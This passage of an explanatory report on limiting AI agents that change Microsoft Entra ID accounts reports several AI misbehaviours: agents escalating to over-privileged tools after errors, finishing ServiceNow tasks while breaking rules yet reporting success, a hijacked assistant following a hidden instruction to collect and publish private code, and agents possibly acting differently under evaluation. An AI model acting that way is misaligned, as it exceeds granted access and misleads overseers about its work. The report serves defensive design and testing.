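| Labels and instruction | 2.9 | 39.3 | 51.1 |

In one task, the model with labels tried each ordinary tool once, got three errors and then used a strong tool. A second attempt with any ordinary tool would have worked. The instruction tells the model to retry before it escalates, which probably explains why the instruction had more effect than the labels.

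The combination appears successful in the first column but much less so in the second. If the staff-changes agent ran on this model under the same conditions, it would use a strong tool for about 26 of the 65 people it handles each month.

Without labels or the instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, made an over-privileged choice in only 1.5 per cent of the tasks, but it completed only 19.9 per cent. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the failure. This counts as an incomplete task in the study, but it is the better outcome for changes to a directory, because the HR administrator can try again later.

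These figures come from simulated tools and scripted errors, so they do not measure how often an agent would overstep in a real directory. The rate could be much lower, since real tools do not fail on every first use. Without failures, Qwen3-8B used a strong tool in only 8.1 per cent of the tasks, although Parkinson and colleagues ran the failure-free test only on the three smallest models. The rate could also be higher, because a real agent may have dozens of overlapping tools and work for longer than the five turns allowed in the test. It also depends on the set-up. On the same tasks, the first study reported 55.9 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B and the follow-up reported 12.9 per cent. Newer models may do better than either study suggests. The follow-up used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to draft the labels but did not test it as an agent.

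The results still show that an instruction can't replace a limit. Even with labels and the instruction, every model used a strong tool in some tasks. An agent can't use a strong tool that the company hasn't connected, however many errors it encounters.

### Short tool lists and checks on inputs

Companies often connect an agent to far more tools than its task needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives an example from GitHub, where programmers store code in repositories. An assistant that summarises the open issues in one repository needs two tools, both read-only. If the user signs in with an older, broad type of token, the assistant gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, and can use them in every repository the user can open.

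The list of tools is only one place to set a limit. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a 2026 paper on access control for agents, adds others, including whether the current step needs the tool, which object or amount the call names and how much data returns to the model. For the staff-changes agent, the company could combine several of these limits:

| Tool | What the model supplies | What ordinary code does |
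|---|---|---|
| Look up a person | Employee number | Returns only the name, department and account status |
| Change a department | Employee number and new department | Checks that HR has recorded this move for today |
| Disable an account | Employee number | Checks that HR has recorded a departure for today |
| End sessions | Employee number | Checks that the account is already disabled |

Separate tools matter because Graph uses the same kind of request to change a department and to disable an account. A single "update user" tool would let the model set which field to change, whereas the code in a "change a department" tool fixes the field, so the model can supply only the person and the department. The company can also remove the three write tools for a trial and keep the lookup.

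The checks on inputs catch errors that a tool list cannot, such as an attempt to disable Priya's account when HR has recorded no departure for her. Like the administrative units, they work only if HR's records are right. They also depend on where the company keeps the access token, because an agent that can read the token and run its own code could skip the tools and send Graph any request the token allows.

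### One account, once, today

The check against HR's records is necessary because an OAuth scope specifies an operation but not what it may be applied to. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. The bank can only ask her whether the agent may make transfers, so she must either allow transfers of any amount to anyone or give up on the task.

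The same gap exists in a directory. "May disable accounts" doesn't specify whose account, how many times or when. "May disable employee 3187's account once, on 30 October" specifies all three. If the agent then misreads a name or follows a false instruction in a ticket, the directory or a server in front of it can reject any request outside those limits.

Rich Authorization Requests, an extension of OAuth, let a program request a permission with this kind of detail. An invented request for one departure could look like this:

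```
{
  "type": "staff-change",
  "actions": ["disable"],
  "identifier": "employee-3187",
  "date": "2026-10-30",
  "uses": 1
}
```

A single-use limit is hard to enforce because a token does not record how often a program has used it. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, describe an agent that is asked to buy one item and passes the job to two other agents. Each may buy one item, so together they can buy two. An agent can also buy twice if it retries after a timeout when the first purchase went through. Zhou and Zhang recommend that the system reserve the permission before anyone acts on it, and that every attempt at the same operation carry the same identifier. Without these safeguards, a repeated request to disable an account would lock an employee out again if HR had noticed an error and re-enabled the account between the two attempts.

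The details of what a user allowed can also be lost before a request reaches the directory. In another of Zhou and Zhang's examples, a user allows an agent to send a summary to Alice. The system records this correctly but then gives the agent a general permission to send mail, so the mail service accepts a message to Bob. Graph's permissions would have the same problem, so the company would need to put its own server in front of Graph to check the employee number and the date, and keep the Graph token on that server.

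Sharma and colleagues make the more basic objection that Rich Authorization Requests require someone to know every value at the time of approval. This is possible for the employee number and the date but harder for group removals, because the agent learns which groups a leaver belongs to only after it has started. The administrator would have to approve either a second request once the agent had the list or each removal separately.

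### Permissions derived from one task

Companies give people permissions by role because nobody could reset them for every task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, a 2026 paper, argues that agents remove this obstacle because their tasks arrive as text, so software can work out the permissions when someone assigns a task. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* likewise advises developers to tie permissions to the current task instead of to a lasting agent identity.

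People can also write the permissions for each task themselves. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) tests a design in which a reviewed file lists the permitted actions and resources for each task. The service checks every request against this file, which the model cannot add to. This approach suits staff changes well because HR already keeps a list of who is moving or leaving.

For tasks that nobody has listed in advance, Sharma and colleagues propose a system they call PAuth. It treats the user's own sentence as the permission, and each service works out for itself which requests that sentence implies. In their main example, a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of her Citi credit card balance from her Chase account if the balance is over $1,000:

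1. The user signs the text of the task, so the agent cannot alter it, and the system sends it to Citi and Chase.
2. A language model at each bank translates the text into a short program. It sees the task and the list of available tools, but no emails, web pages or other outside text.
3. Ordinary code extracts from this program the one request the bank should expect. Chase's version is a transfer to the user's Citi account, for a quarter of the balance, on condition that the balance is over $1,000.
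4. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi replies with $1,200 and signs a record of where the number came from.
5. The agent asks Chase to transfer $300 and attaches Citi's signed record.
6. Chase checks the signature, confirms that 1,200 is more than 1,000, divides it by four and accepts the transfer because the amounts match.

If the agent asks for $301 instead, or names another recipient, Chase does not make the transfer unless the user approves it. The check works the same way whether the agent made a mistake or followed a prompt injection.

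A directory could use the same method. The task might be "disable employee 3187's account if her leaving date is today". The HR application would sign the leaving date, and a server in front of the directory would check the date and the employee number before passing on the request. A comment in a ticket could not change the date or the number. The server would hold the company's OAuth tokens, so an intruder who took it over could bypass the checks.

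Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks in banking, team chat, office work, travel and shopping. They also sent 634 requests that went beyond the tasks, for example by changing a recipient or skipping a condition. PAuth stopped all 634 and referred them to the user. After the researchers rewrote the vague tasks, the agent finished all 100 without an extra approval. With the original wording, it finished 71 without one.

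The figure of 71 is the better guide to what a company would see at first. One of the original tasks is to add a new colleague to "the necessary channels", and staff often write to each other like this. The researchers also wrote the 634 requests themselves, and they acknowledge that their tasks were favourable because most were clear and complete. Removing a leaver from their groups might be harder, since the short programs cannot contain loops and nobody knows in advance how many groups there will be.

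PAuth also sends the text of the task to every connected service that uses it. Sharma and colleagues consider this unavoidable, because a service cannot check a request against a task it has not received. This could be a serious drawback when the task concerns an employee's departure that the company has not yet announced.

### Elastic least privilege

An agent that fixes software one day and writes reports the next needs permissions that change as it works. For such agents, Parkinson and colleagues propose elastic least privilege, in which the agent keeps a few permissions at all times and borrows others for short periods. Its owner and the company's security team set three boundaries:

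- **Baseline:** the permissions the agent always has, such as reading the public issues in a repository.
- **Envelope:** the most it can borrow without a change of policy.
- **Ceiling:** operations and combinations of permissions that it can never have.

Each loan has a time limit. The proposal suggests a weight of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering, and a maximum loan of 60 minutes divided by the weight. The agent can therefore borrow a read permission for an hour and a write permission for 20 minutes. It pays for its loans from a budget that refills over time:

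**cost per minute = *s* × (*h*₁*w*₁ + *h*₂*w*₂ + …)**

Here *w* is the weight of each borrowed permission. The factor *h* rises above 1 if the agent has made many requests recently. The multiplier *s* rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination, and equals 1 / (1 − *f*), where *f* is the share of the combination it already has.

The main forbidden combination has three parts: reading untrusted text, reading sensitive data, and changing or sending something outside the agent's own session. An agent with one part uses its budget at 1.5 times the basic rate, and an agent with two uses it at three times that rate. The system refuses the third part however much of the budget remains. Returning a permission does not reset the count, because what the model read may still be in its context.

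The proposal illustrates this with a programming assistant that has a budget of 600 units. To repair a failing build, the assistant borrows permission to read the code, adds permission to write six minutes later, and returns both after another six minutes. This uses 93 units. Borrowing both for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240. In a second task, the assistant encounters a hidden instruction to collect the user's private code and publish it. It borrows access to eight private repositories before its remaining budget is too small to borrow another, and the ceiling blocks its attempt to publish.

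Parkinson and colleagues say that these numbers come from a short simulation with values chosen for illustration. In their example, the assistant can still read eight private repositories that it has no reason to open. They acknowledge that the budget limits exposure and not harm, since a disclosure can take seconds. They suggest forbidding such access or requiring approval for each use. The guarantees also require every permission to pass through the system that makes the loans. An administrator's token stored in an MCP server would bypass that system.

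The agent sees each tool's price before choosing one and can save money by returning a permission early. Parkinson and colleagues call it an open question whether agents will respond to these prices. The labels in the follow-up to ToolPrivBench are a first test of the idea. They changed the order in which models tried tools more than which tools they ended up using. That experiment had no budget, so a price the agent has to pay could still work better.

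For staff changes, the length of time an agent holds a permission is a poor measure of risk. An agent allowed to disable accounts for 20 minutes could disable hundreds, so a limit on the number of accounts per day would be much tighter. The ceiling suits staff changes better than a time limit does. If the agent reads free-text tickets and confidential HR records and can also write to the directory, it has all three parts of the forbidden combination, and the system would refuse the write permission. Giving the agent structured fields instead of tickets, or using a separate script to make the writes, would avoid this.

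### When the task changes midway

Any limit set at the start can turn out to be wrong. If the HR administrator asks the agent to move Daniel to Finance, the agent may find that his department is read-only in Entra ID because the company manages it in Active Directory. It would then need a permission that nobody planned for.

Most of the designers would have the agent ask for more access when it needs it. The Model Context Protocol recommends starting with few scopes and requesting more when necessary, according to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026). PAuth refers a request that does not fit the task to the user. Zhou and Zhang suggest that the agent first explore with limited access, then look for a plan that fits the permissions it already has, and ask for more only if it finds none. In Daniel's case, the agent could check where the company manages his department before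 anyone gives it write access.

A permission can also lose its justification before the agent uses it. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a trading order that waits in a queue while the agent's trading limit falls. The order carries the version number of the permission in force when someone approved the order, and the system rejects the order if that number is out of date. Shajari tested this only with a simulated broker, but the idea would still be useful for directory changes. If HR approved Priya's departure in the morning and corrected the record at noon, the afternoon's request to disable her account would fail.

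An ordinary token cannot adapt to the agent's current task because its contents are fixed once a server issues it. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) therefore attaches conditions to the delegation itself, such as a ten-second expiry or a requirement for secure hardware. These conditions are checked when the agent makes a request.

### When a model writes the policy

PAuth relies on a language model to translate the task, so the model's output still affects what an agent may do. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that this kind of translation can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt might lead to a request for more than the user intended.

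Sharma and colleagues reply that the translating model receives no outside text and that the system refuses whatever the translation does not explicitly allow. A faulty translation will therefore usually block a legitimate request. It would let a wrong request through only if it contained the same wrong account number or amount as that request.

This is convincing for random errors, but less so when the agent and the translating model misread a sentence in the same way. Both could read the manager's message about Priya as saying she is leaving the company, and the request to disable her account would then match the policy. Sharma and colleagues treat ambiguity as a separate problem and suggest that the agent restate the task for the user to confirm. For staff changes, a fixed choice between "move" and "departure" would remove the ambiguity without a model writing any policy.

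Software that looks for the narrowest set of permissions can also find more than one, with no good way to choose between them. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* points out that MiniScope, a system that selects permissions for an agent's plan, picks the minimum under a cost model, with no discussion of whether there is only one best answer. For example, a leaving date can be recorded in Entra ID using either a Global Administrator's sign-in or an application permission, and someone at the company has to decide which risk the company would rather take.

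### When people approve everything

Most of these designs require a person to approve requests that fall outside the limits, and people get used to pressing "Accept". Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93 per cent of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, but someone who approves nearly everything is likely to miss the rare request that matters.

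The designs try to reduce the number of decisions users must make. With PAuth, the user approves one task instead of each request, which made a difference in the 44 test tasks that needed at least three tool calls. In the illustration of elastic least privilege, the owner of the hijacked assistant receives a single request covering 22 private repositories. During a summary of public issues, such a request is also much easier to recognise as suspicious than a request for one repository. Zhou and Zhang would let one approval cover later requests as long as its conditions hold.

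Fewer prompts help only if the person can understand the ones that remain. Parkinson and colleagues want the system to write each prompt's explanation from its own records, because a false instruction could influence the agent's account of why it needs more access. For staff changes, the HR administrator would then see the employee number, type of change and date, as recorded by HR.

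## Judging a read-only demonstration

People usually see an agent at work before their company decides on any of these limits. The first demonstration is often read-only, because a supplier or an internal team can then use the real tenant without putting anyone's account at risk. This is a sensible start, but the same people may soon have to decide whether the agent should also make changes, and they need to know how much they can learn from the demonstration about that decision. Microsoft's MCP Server for Enterprise is a useful example because Microsoft has documented how it works and what it cannot do.

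### One question, from prompt to answer

According to Microsoft, the server gives the model three tools. One searches for example requests, one runs the chosen request, and one returns the fields that a type of record contains, such as a user's department. Each user can make up to 100 calls a minute. Microsoft lists 36 scopes for the server, all delegated and read-only.

When an administrator asks "How many users do we have?", something can go wrong at each step, and some errors are much easier to spot than others:

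| Step | Possible error | Would the administrator notice? |
|---|---|---|
| The model interprets the question as a request for a count | It counts accounts when she meant employees | Only if she has a rough idea of the right number |
| The first tool searches its catalogue of examples | It finds no suitable example | Perhaps, if the answer is slow or vague |
| The model selects `GET /users/$count` | It selects the count of guests instead | Yes, if she reads the request that ran |
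| The server checks her rights and the client's scopes, then passes the request to Graph | It refuses a request that it should allow | Yes, because she gets an error |
| The model reports 10,930 users | It reports a different number from the one Graph returned | Yes, if she compares the two |

The first error is the hardest to see because every later step works correctly. `GET /users/$count` correctly returns 10,930, but that count includes guests and disabled accounts, so it is the wrong number for someone buying a licence for each employee.

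Microsoft may add write operations later. Luca Spolidoro, who works on AI for Entra at Microsoft, discussed a roadmap for them in the Entra.Chat podcast episode *The "Secret Sauce" Behind Microsoft's New MCP Server* (2025). The server was still read-only in August 2026, and Microsoft does not seem to have announced write support by early October. According to *Howto Analyze Provisioning Logs*, Microsoft's documentation now refers administrators to the server's GitHub page for its current limits, so a company should check there first.

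### What a correct answer shows

A correct count shows that the model can find a suitable request and report the result accurately. The standard set-up hardly tests whether the server respects the user's rights. The administrator types her questions in Visual Studio Code, which gets every scope by default, and Microsoft's guide tells her to sign in with an administrator account. She may therefore never see the server refuse a request.

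A better demonstration would include a request that is refused. For example, a user with the Reports Reader role can read provisioning logs if the client has the scope `MCP.ProvisioningLog.Read.All`. The team could set up a client with only that scope, sign in as a Reports Reader and ask which accounts the provisioning service failed to create. It could then ask for a list of administrators, and that request should fail.

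Harder questions are also more informative than counts. *Testing the MCP Server for Enterprise* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) describes a trial in the writer's own tenant. The server gave the right number of SharePoint sites connected to Teams and a reasonable summary of where guest accounts came from. When asked which people with an expensive licence, Microsoft 365 E5, were not making full use of it, the model replied with a PowerShell script that didn't work. The script used a command from a version of Microsoft's tools replaced in 2023, and it could not reliably find E5 licences because Microsoft sells them under several product codes.

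He called the server "a nice tool to demo at a technology exhibition" but not ready for serious work. He was only one person testing an early preview, and the server may do better with newer models. His test still shows that a demonstration proves little if the presenter chose all the questions.

Scripts also offer a way around the read-only limit, because an administrator would run them outside the server. The E5 script only read data, but if asked for a script to remove the unused licences, the model could have written one that changed accounts.

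A wrong answer can also lead to a wrong write without any script. One of Microsoft's sample questions is which users have not signed in during the last 30 days. If an administrator disables everyone on the resulting list, she may lock out an employee on parental leave, or someone the model included by mistake. The directory's log will record that she disabled the account, but not that the list came from an agent.

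### What a query cannot test

Some failures occur only when an agent changes something, so no number of correct queries can rule them out:

| What can go wrong with a write | Example from staff changes | Why the user count does not test it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent picks the wrong object | It disables the account of the other Priya | A count does not require the model to pick out one person |
| The write has downstream effects | A new department removes someone's access to the quoting tool | A read does not trigger membership rules |
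| Only some of the writes succeed | The agent disables an account but fails to end its sessions | A failed query leaves nothing half-changed |
| The agent repeats a write | A retry overwrites a correction that HR made in the meantime | Asking for the count twice changes nothing |
| Someone has to reverse the write | The agent has removed ten group memberships and kept no list of them | There is nothing to undo |

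A read-only demonstration can partly test the first row. The presenter could ask the agent to find Priya's account in a tenant with two Priyas, and the audience could see whether it asks which one. This is a fair test of lookup, but it does not show whether the agent would also ask when it has a write tool and an instruction to finish the job.

Speed also matters more with writes. A limit of 100 calls a minute is generous for someone asking questions. If the same limit applied to writes, the staff-changes agent could send its 340 monthly writes in under four minutes, and the 500 mistaken moves to Finance caused by the faulty search would take five minutes.

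### How often agents answer identity questions correctly

A few chosen questions cannot give an error rate, but researchers at Sola Security have measured one for their own agent. In *Sola-Visibility-ISPM*, Engelberg, Koutsyi and colleagues (2026) asked it 77 questions about the live accounts and settings of a real company that used Okta, Google Workspace and Amazon's cloud platform, AWS. Most of the questions, such as whether any AWS policy allows every action on every resource, came from published security checklists. The agent turned each question into database queries, ran them and wrote an answer.

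Five security experts then gave each answer 1 if it was fully right, 0.5 if it was partly right and 0 if it was wrong. The average grade, which the researchers call expert accuracy, was 0.84. The share of fully right answers, or strict success, was 0.77. The published rates for each group of questions correspond to these counts:

| Questions about | Asked | Fully right | Partly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
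| AWS settings | 39 | 35 | 4 | 0 |
| Google Workspace settings | 14 | 10 | 1 | 3 |
| Okta settings | 10 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Lists of accounts and other identities | 14 | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| **Total** | **77** | **59** | **11** | **7** |

AWS accounts for half of the questions and most of the correct answers. On the other 38 questions, which are closer to directory work, the agent was fully correct on 24, or 63 per cent. Each row covers few questions, though, so one more correct answer about Okta would raise its rate from 50 to 60 per cent.

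Engelberg and colleagues also had two language models grade the answers and used the lower grade. On the Google Workspace questions, that grade differed from the experts' by an average of 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1. A supplier who says a second model checks every answer should therefore have to show how often that model agrees with a person who knows the tenant.

The company's next benchmark, described in *Cross-Vendor Sola ISPM Benchmark* (Yavin, Engelberg and colleagues, 2026), has 50 harder questions. Each requires data from at least two of eight connected systems, including an HR application, Okta and Entra ID. One question that would suit the staff-changes company well is which former employees still have access to any connected system.

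The difficulty is that the systems do not share a common identifier. The agent has to work out, for example, that an Okta account called j.doe belongs to the person who uses a developer role in AWS. Yavin and colleagues tested four models with different amounts of help. With full context, a model received the structure of the databases, a map of how records in different systems connect, and example queries. The results for Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest of the four, were:

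| Measure | No context | Full context |
|---|---|---|
| Average grade | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Correct overall verdict, such as yes or no | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| Answers that were fully right | 44% | 60% |
| Answers that were wrong | 28% | 4% |

The other three models, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, also got between 56 and 61 per cent of the answers fully right with full context. The agent often gave the right verdict but an incomplete list of the accounts involved. That may be good enough for a manager who wants to know whether any leavers still have access, but not for someone who has to remove it, because any leaver missing from the list would keep their access and any employee wrongly included would lose theirs.

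These figures call for some caution. Sola sells the agent and the context that improved its results. Language models did all the grading this time, although an expert had checked the reference answers. The paper also gives two different average grades for GPT-5.5 with full context, 0.69 and 0.74. But the gap between verdicts and complete answers appears with all four models, and Sola had no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate it.

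### If each answer triggered a write

In the first Sola benchmark, 23 per cent of the answers were wrong or incomplete. If the staff-changes agent failed at the same rate and made a change after each answer, it would mishandle about 15 of its 65 people every month. It would act on a wrong answer for about six of them and on an incomplete answer for about nine. If an incomplete answer listed only eight of a leaver's ten groups, she would keep her membership of the other two.

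This is an illustration, not a forecast. Finding an employee by number is much easier than searching a whole tenant for risky settings, so the staff-changes agent should read more accurately. The company's other limits would also reject some of the writes that result from wrong answers, such as an attempt to disable someone who is not in the leavers' unit. But the 23 per cent covers only mistakes in reading, and an agent with the right answer can still send the wrong write or send the right one twice.

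An agent that handles each person correctly 99 per cent of the time may still not be accurate enough. If it handles 65 people a month and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in a month is 1 − 0.99⁶⁵, or about 48 per cent. A demonstration with a dozen questions cannot distinguish this agent from one that is right 90 per cent of the time.

### Agents that finish the task and break a rule

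The Sola tests end when the agent answers. In *World of Workflows*, Gupta, Li and colleagues (2026) instead had agents make changes and then checked the rest of the system. They used ServiceNow, a platform companies use to manage IT requests, incidents and equipment. Their copy had 55 active workflows and more than 4,000 business rules, which automatically change other records, much as membership rules do in Entra ID. The agents worked through an MCP server with 108 tools.

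One of the paper's examples concerns equipment that requires a security clearance:

1. The agent assigns another device to a user, and the response reports success.
2. The user now has more than three devices, so a workflow lowers her clearance by one level.
3. A second workflow takes away any device that requires the higher clearance.
4. The agent, which has received no information about the lower clearance, assigns her another restricted device. This breaks the company's rule, but the response again reports success.

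The benchmark has 234 tasks. In 50 of them, the agent has to complete a job of about 13 steps without breaking a stated rule, such as a limit of three active incidents per person at a time. Gupta and colleagues ran these tasks both with the agent seeing only its tools' responses and with it also seeing a log of the database changes that followed each action.

| Model | Finished, responses only | Finished without breaking a rule, responses only | Finished, with logs | Finished without breaking a rule, with logs |
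|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 22% | 2% | 32% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 6% | 42% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% | 4% | 58% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% | 8% | 36% | 14% |

Given only responses, Sonnet 4.5 finished 16 of the 50 tasks and broke a rule in 14 of those 16. If a supplier had demonstrated these 16 tasks and shown only the agent's screen, the audience could have counted all 16 as successes.

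The logs helped, but less than the last column suggests. With them, Sonnet 4.5 finished 29 tasks but broke a rule in 14 of them. The number of finished tasks in which a rule was broken also changed little for the other models: from 10 to 9 for GPT-5.1, from 16 to 13 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 9 to 11 for Opus 4.5. The agents finished more tasks properly with the logs, but finishing a task still wasn't a reliable sign of success.

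One reason may be the length of the logs. A single sample update to an incident produced 88 logged changes in four tables, even though Gupta and colleagues had left out background system tables. Many of the changes were routine record-keeping, such as new entries for performance statistics, but an agent has to read through them to find one that matters. Logs also doubled the average cost of a task with Sonnet 4.5, from $1.79 to $3.60, and an agent often needs broader read permissions to see them. A company could avoid granting those permissions by having a separate program compare the records before and after each write.

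The models were poor at predicting side effects. When Gupta and colleagues gave them a series of actions and asked which fields would change, they got the complete set right less than 10 per cent of the time on average. Some of the 50 tasks were impossible to complete within the rules. The prompt told the agents to report such tasks, but none of the models identified one. The agents also rarely tried to undo a violation.

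These percentages do not apply directly to a directory. ServiceNow has different rules, and experts built the tasks around sequences of actions they knew would cause violations, so ordinary work should cause violations less often. All four models also have successors, including the later GPT, Gemini and Claude models in the cross-vendor Sola benchmark, which tested only reading. Results on the current version of an agent's model would be more useful to anyone choosing one now.

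Even a better model would have to predict or look up the downstream effects of a change in Entra ID, because Microsoft Graph's response does not include them.

### How a reader's pilot gains write access

After a successful demonstration, a company often runs a pilot with a reader role and read scopes. The pilot can gain write access in small steps, and none of them need look like the approval of a new system. To make a write, a delegated agent needs a suitable tool as well as the scope and the user's rights. A pilot might acquire all three like this:

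| Change | Reason at the time | Write tool? | Write scope? | User with write rights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pilot starts with a reader's account | The company wants reports on inactive accounts | No | No | No |
| An administrator signs in instead | The reader's account could not answer some questions | No | No | Yes |
| A developer connects a second MCP server | The team wants help with test accounts | Yes | No | Yes |
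| An administrator approves `User.ReadWrite.All` | The new server returned a permission error | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The second row is the easiest to overlook. Changing the account gives the agent no new abilities at first, because the server still accepts only reads. But once the last two changes are in place, the agent can write with the administrator's rights. Set-up instructions can lead teams to make this change. Connecting an agent built in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making agents, requires an account with the Cloud Application Administrator role, plus any roles the agent's requests need. The team may keep using that account after set-up.

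Microsoft suggests that administrators copy the requests the server displays into their own scripts. This is useful, but it can also lead from reading to writing. A developer may copy a request for finding inactive accounts, add one line that disables them, and give the script to the agent as a tool.

With application permissions, a single setting can turn a read-only pilot into an agent that can write. Glama, an online directory of MCP servers, lists an administration server that needs no signed-in user. The server is read-only by default, but whoever starts it can turn on its write tools with the option `--allow-writes`. Graph will reject the writes unless the company approved write permissions when the server was installed. The listing contains the developer's own description, but any server with both read and write tools could have the same design.

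Microsoft's server could cause a similar problem if it gains write operations and write scopes. An administrator who reran the old set-up command might then grant those scopes unintentionally. Microsoft advises checking a client's current scopes before adding new ones, to avoid unintended access.

The team's monitoring for the pilot may miss the change. Microsoft recommends tracking what the server does by filtering Graph's activity logs by the server's application ID, but this filter excludes writes that go through a second server, because they have a different ID. A reviewer should instead search the logs for requests from every program the agent can use and check each request's method. `PATCH` and `DELETE` requests are attempts to change something, and `POST` requests often are.

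Entra ID is also getting a more general check called Drift Detection. Gerke's German news article, *Microsoft verschärft die Identitätskontrolle*, describes it as a daily report on differences between the permissions a company intended and those it granted. Gerke does not say whether it covers agents, so a company should find out before relying on it.

The simplest protection is to approve a specific configuration instead of a project. The approval would list the MCP servers, their tools, the scopes and application permissions, and the roles of each person who signs in. A change to any of these would suspend the approval until someone reviewed the new combination. For the pilot in the table, the first review would happen when the administrator replaced the reader, before the agent could write.

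### Questions for the presenter

A good presenter should be able to answer some of these questions on the spot. Others may require a test tenant.

1. **Which account is signed in, and which roles and scopes does it use?** Ask the presenter to repeat a question with an account that should get a refusal.
2. **Can we choose the questions?** Include one that requires a complete list of accounts, and check the list against one that the company has already verified.
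3. **Can we see every request that ran?** This should include failed requests and any script the model wrote.
4. **What does the agent do when two people match?** Use two accounts with the same first name and leave out the department.
5. **What else will change when the agent makes its first write?** Ask for a written prediction, then compare it with the groups, licences and applications in a test tenant.
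6. **What happens if the second of three writes fails?** The answer should explain how the HR administrator would find out which changes went through.
7. **What happens if Graph makes a change but its response never arrives?** An agent that simply tries again may overwrite someone's correction.
8. **Who can undo a wrong write, and from what record?** For group removals, that record has to include the groups the person belonged to beforehand.
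9. **Which model gave these answers, and will the company get the same one?** Error rates for one model may not apply to its replacement.
10. **What would have to change for this agent to write, and who could change it alone?** If the answer is one developer with one setting, the company should review the agent as if it could already write.

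## Testing writes before production

A presenter can answer several of those questions only with an agent that makes real changes, and the first accounts it changes should not belong to employees. A company can introduce writes in four stages, each revealing errors that the earlier stages cannot.

| Stage | What the agent changes | Errors it can reveal | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test tenant | Invented accounts | Wrong person, wrong field, missing permission, careless retries | Effects in applications that the test tenant lacks |
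| Previews in the real tenant | Nothing | Policies that would block people, lists that are too long | Effects of writes that have no preview |
| A small group of real accounts | About ten people | Effects in the company's own applications | Rare errors, and problems that only large numbers cause |
| Wider use | Everyone who moves or leaves | Rare errors, after they have happened | Errors that nobody checks for |

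### The May 2026 government guidance

Six cybersecurity agencies from five countries recommend a similar progression in joint guidance, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency announced on 1 May (CISA, 2026). *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) advises testing an agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment, before using it in production. It then recommends giving the agent more access and independence in phases, and using ongoing evaluations to decide when to extend or reduce its access.

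The agencies also say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Staff changes don't fit that description well, because a mistake can lock someone out or give them the wrong access, so a company that lets an agent make these changes is going further than the agencies advise. For repetitive tasks, the agencies suggest considering other solutions, which may carry less risk than an agent. This supports the design in which the agent only reads and proposes changes while an ordinary script makes them.

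### The test tenant

A test tenant is a separate instance of the directory, filled with invented people. Mistakes there harm nobody, so awkward cases can be tested safely. The tenant should contain two users named Priya, a departing employee who owns a group, and an account whose department is read-only because the company manages it in Active Directory. It also needs copies of the real membership rules, licence assignments and sign-in policies, because without them a department change has no further effects to test.

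The company can also cause failures on purpose, a method the agencies call chaos testing. The server between the agent and Graph could reject the second of three writes, or make a change and then discard Graph's response. The team would see whether the agent stops, reports the problem or tries again.

The main gap in a test tenant is connected applications. Four of the 11 further changes that followed Daniel's move to Finance were in connected applications, so a test tenant without them could show at most seven. Some suppliers offer test copies of their products, but for the rest the company has to wait until the third stage. A test tenant that does not synchronise with Active Directory also cannot show when moving an account to another organisational unit removes it from the cloud.

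The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation, so a test may not show how an agent will act in production. An account called "Test User 7" makes a test easy to recognise. Realistic names and tickets make the results more informative, but they can't remove the problem. The agencies also note that small changes in wording can alter the results of existing evaluations, so the team should phrase the same request in several ways, such as "Priya is leaving Finance on Friday" and "Friday is Priya's last day in Finance".

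The test agent should have no token for the real tenant. Otherwise, one wrong line in a settings file could send its test writes to employees' accounts.

### Scoring a test

An agent can do what its user asked and still cause harm. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list to achieve what its user wanted. The user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the agent could not reverse it. A test that checked only whether the user got what she wanted would have passed. Gupta and colleagues also found in *World of Workflows* that agents often finished a task but broke a rule.

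A stricter test compares the whole tenant before and after:

1. Write down every change that the task should cause, including downstream effects.
2. Record the state of all accounts, groups, licences, roles and connected applications.
3. Let the agent do the task.
4. Wait for membership rules, licensing and provisioning to finish. Provisioning alone may need 40 minutes.
5. Record the state again and list every difference.
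6. Count the task as passed only if the differences match the expected list exactly.

For Daniel's move, the expected list has 12 entries: the department change and its 11 downstream effects. Some possible results are:

| Differences found | Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The 12 expected changes and nothing else | Pass | The agent and the rules worked as planned |
| 11 of the 12, because Daniel still has an account in the quoting tool | Fail | Provisioning failed or the team measured too early |
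| All 12, and another Daniel is now in Finance too | Fail | The agent's search matched two people |
| All 12, and Daniel has joined a group that nobody predicted | Fail | The expected list missed a membership rule |

The last result may not be the agent's fault, but it should still count as a failure because it shows that the company did not know what it was approving. Someone should investigate the rule before deciding whether to add the group to the expected list.

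Some differences come from background activity, such as a new last sign-in time. The team should decide which fields to ignore before the test, because people may be tempted later to dismiss an inconvenient change as noise. A separate program should make the comparison, since the agent's account of its work could contain the same error as the work.

For some tests, the expected list of changes should be empty, because a test set of only clear requests would reward an agent that always acts. If a ticket reads only "Priya is leaving" and the tenant has two Priyas, the agent passes by changing nothing and asking which one. The agencies likewise advise that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person.

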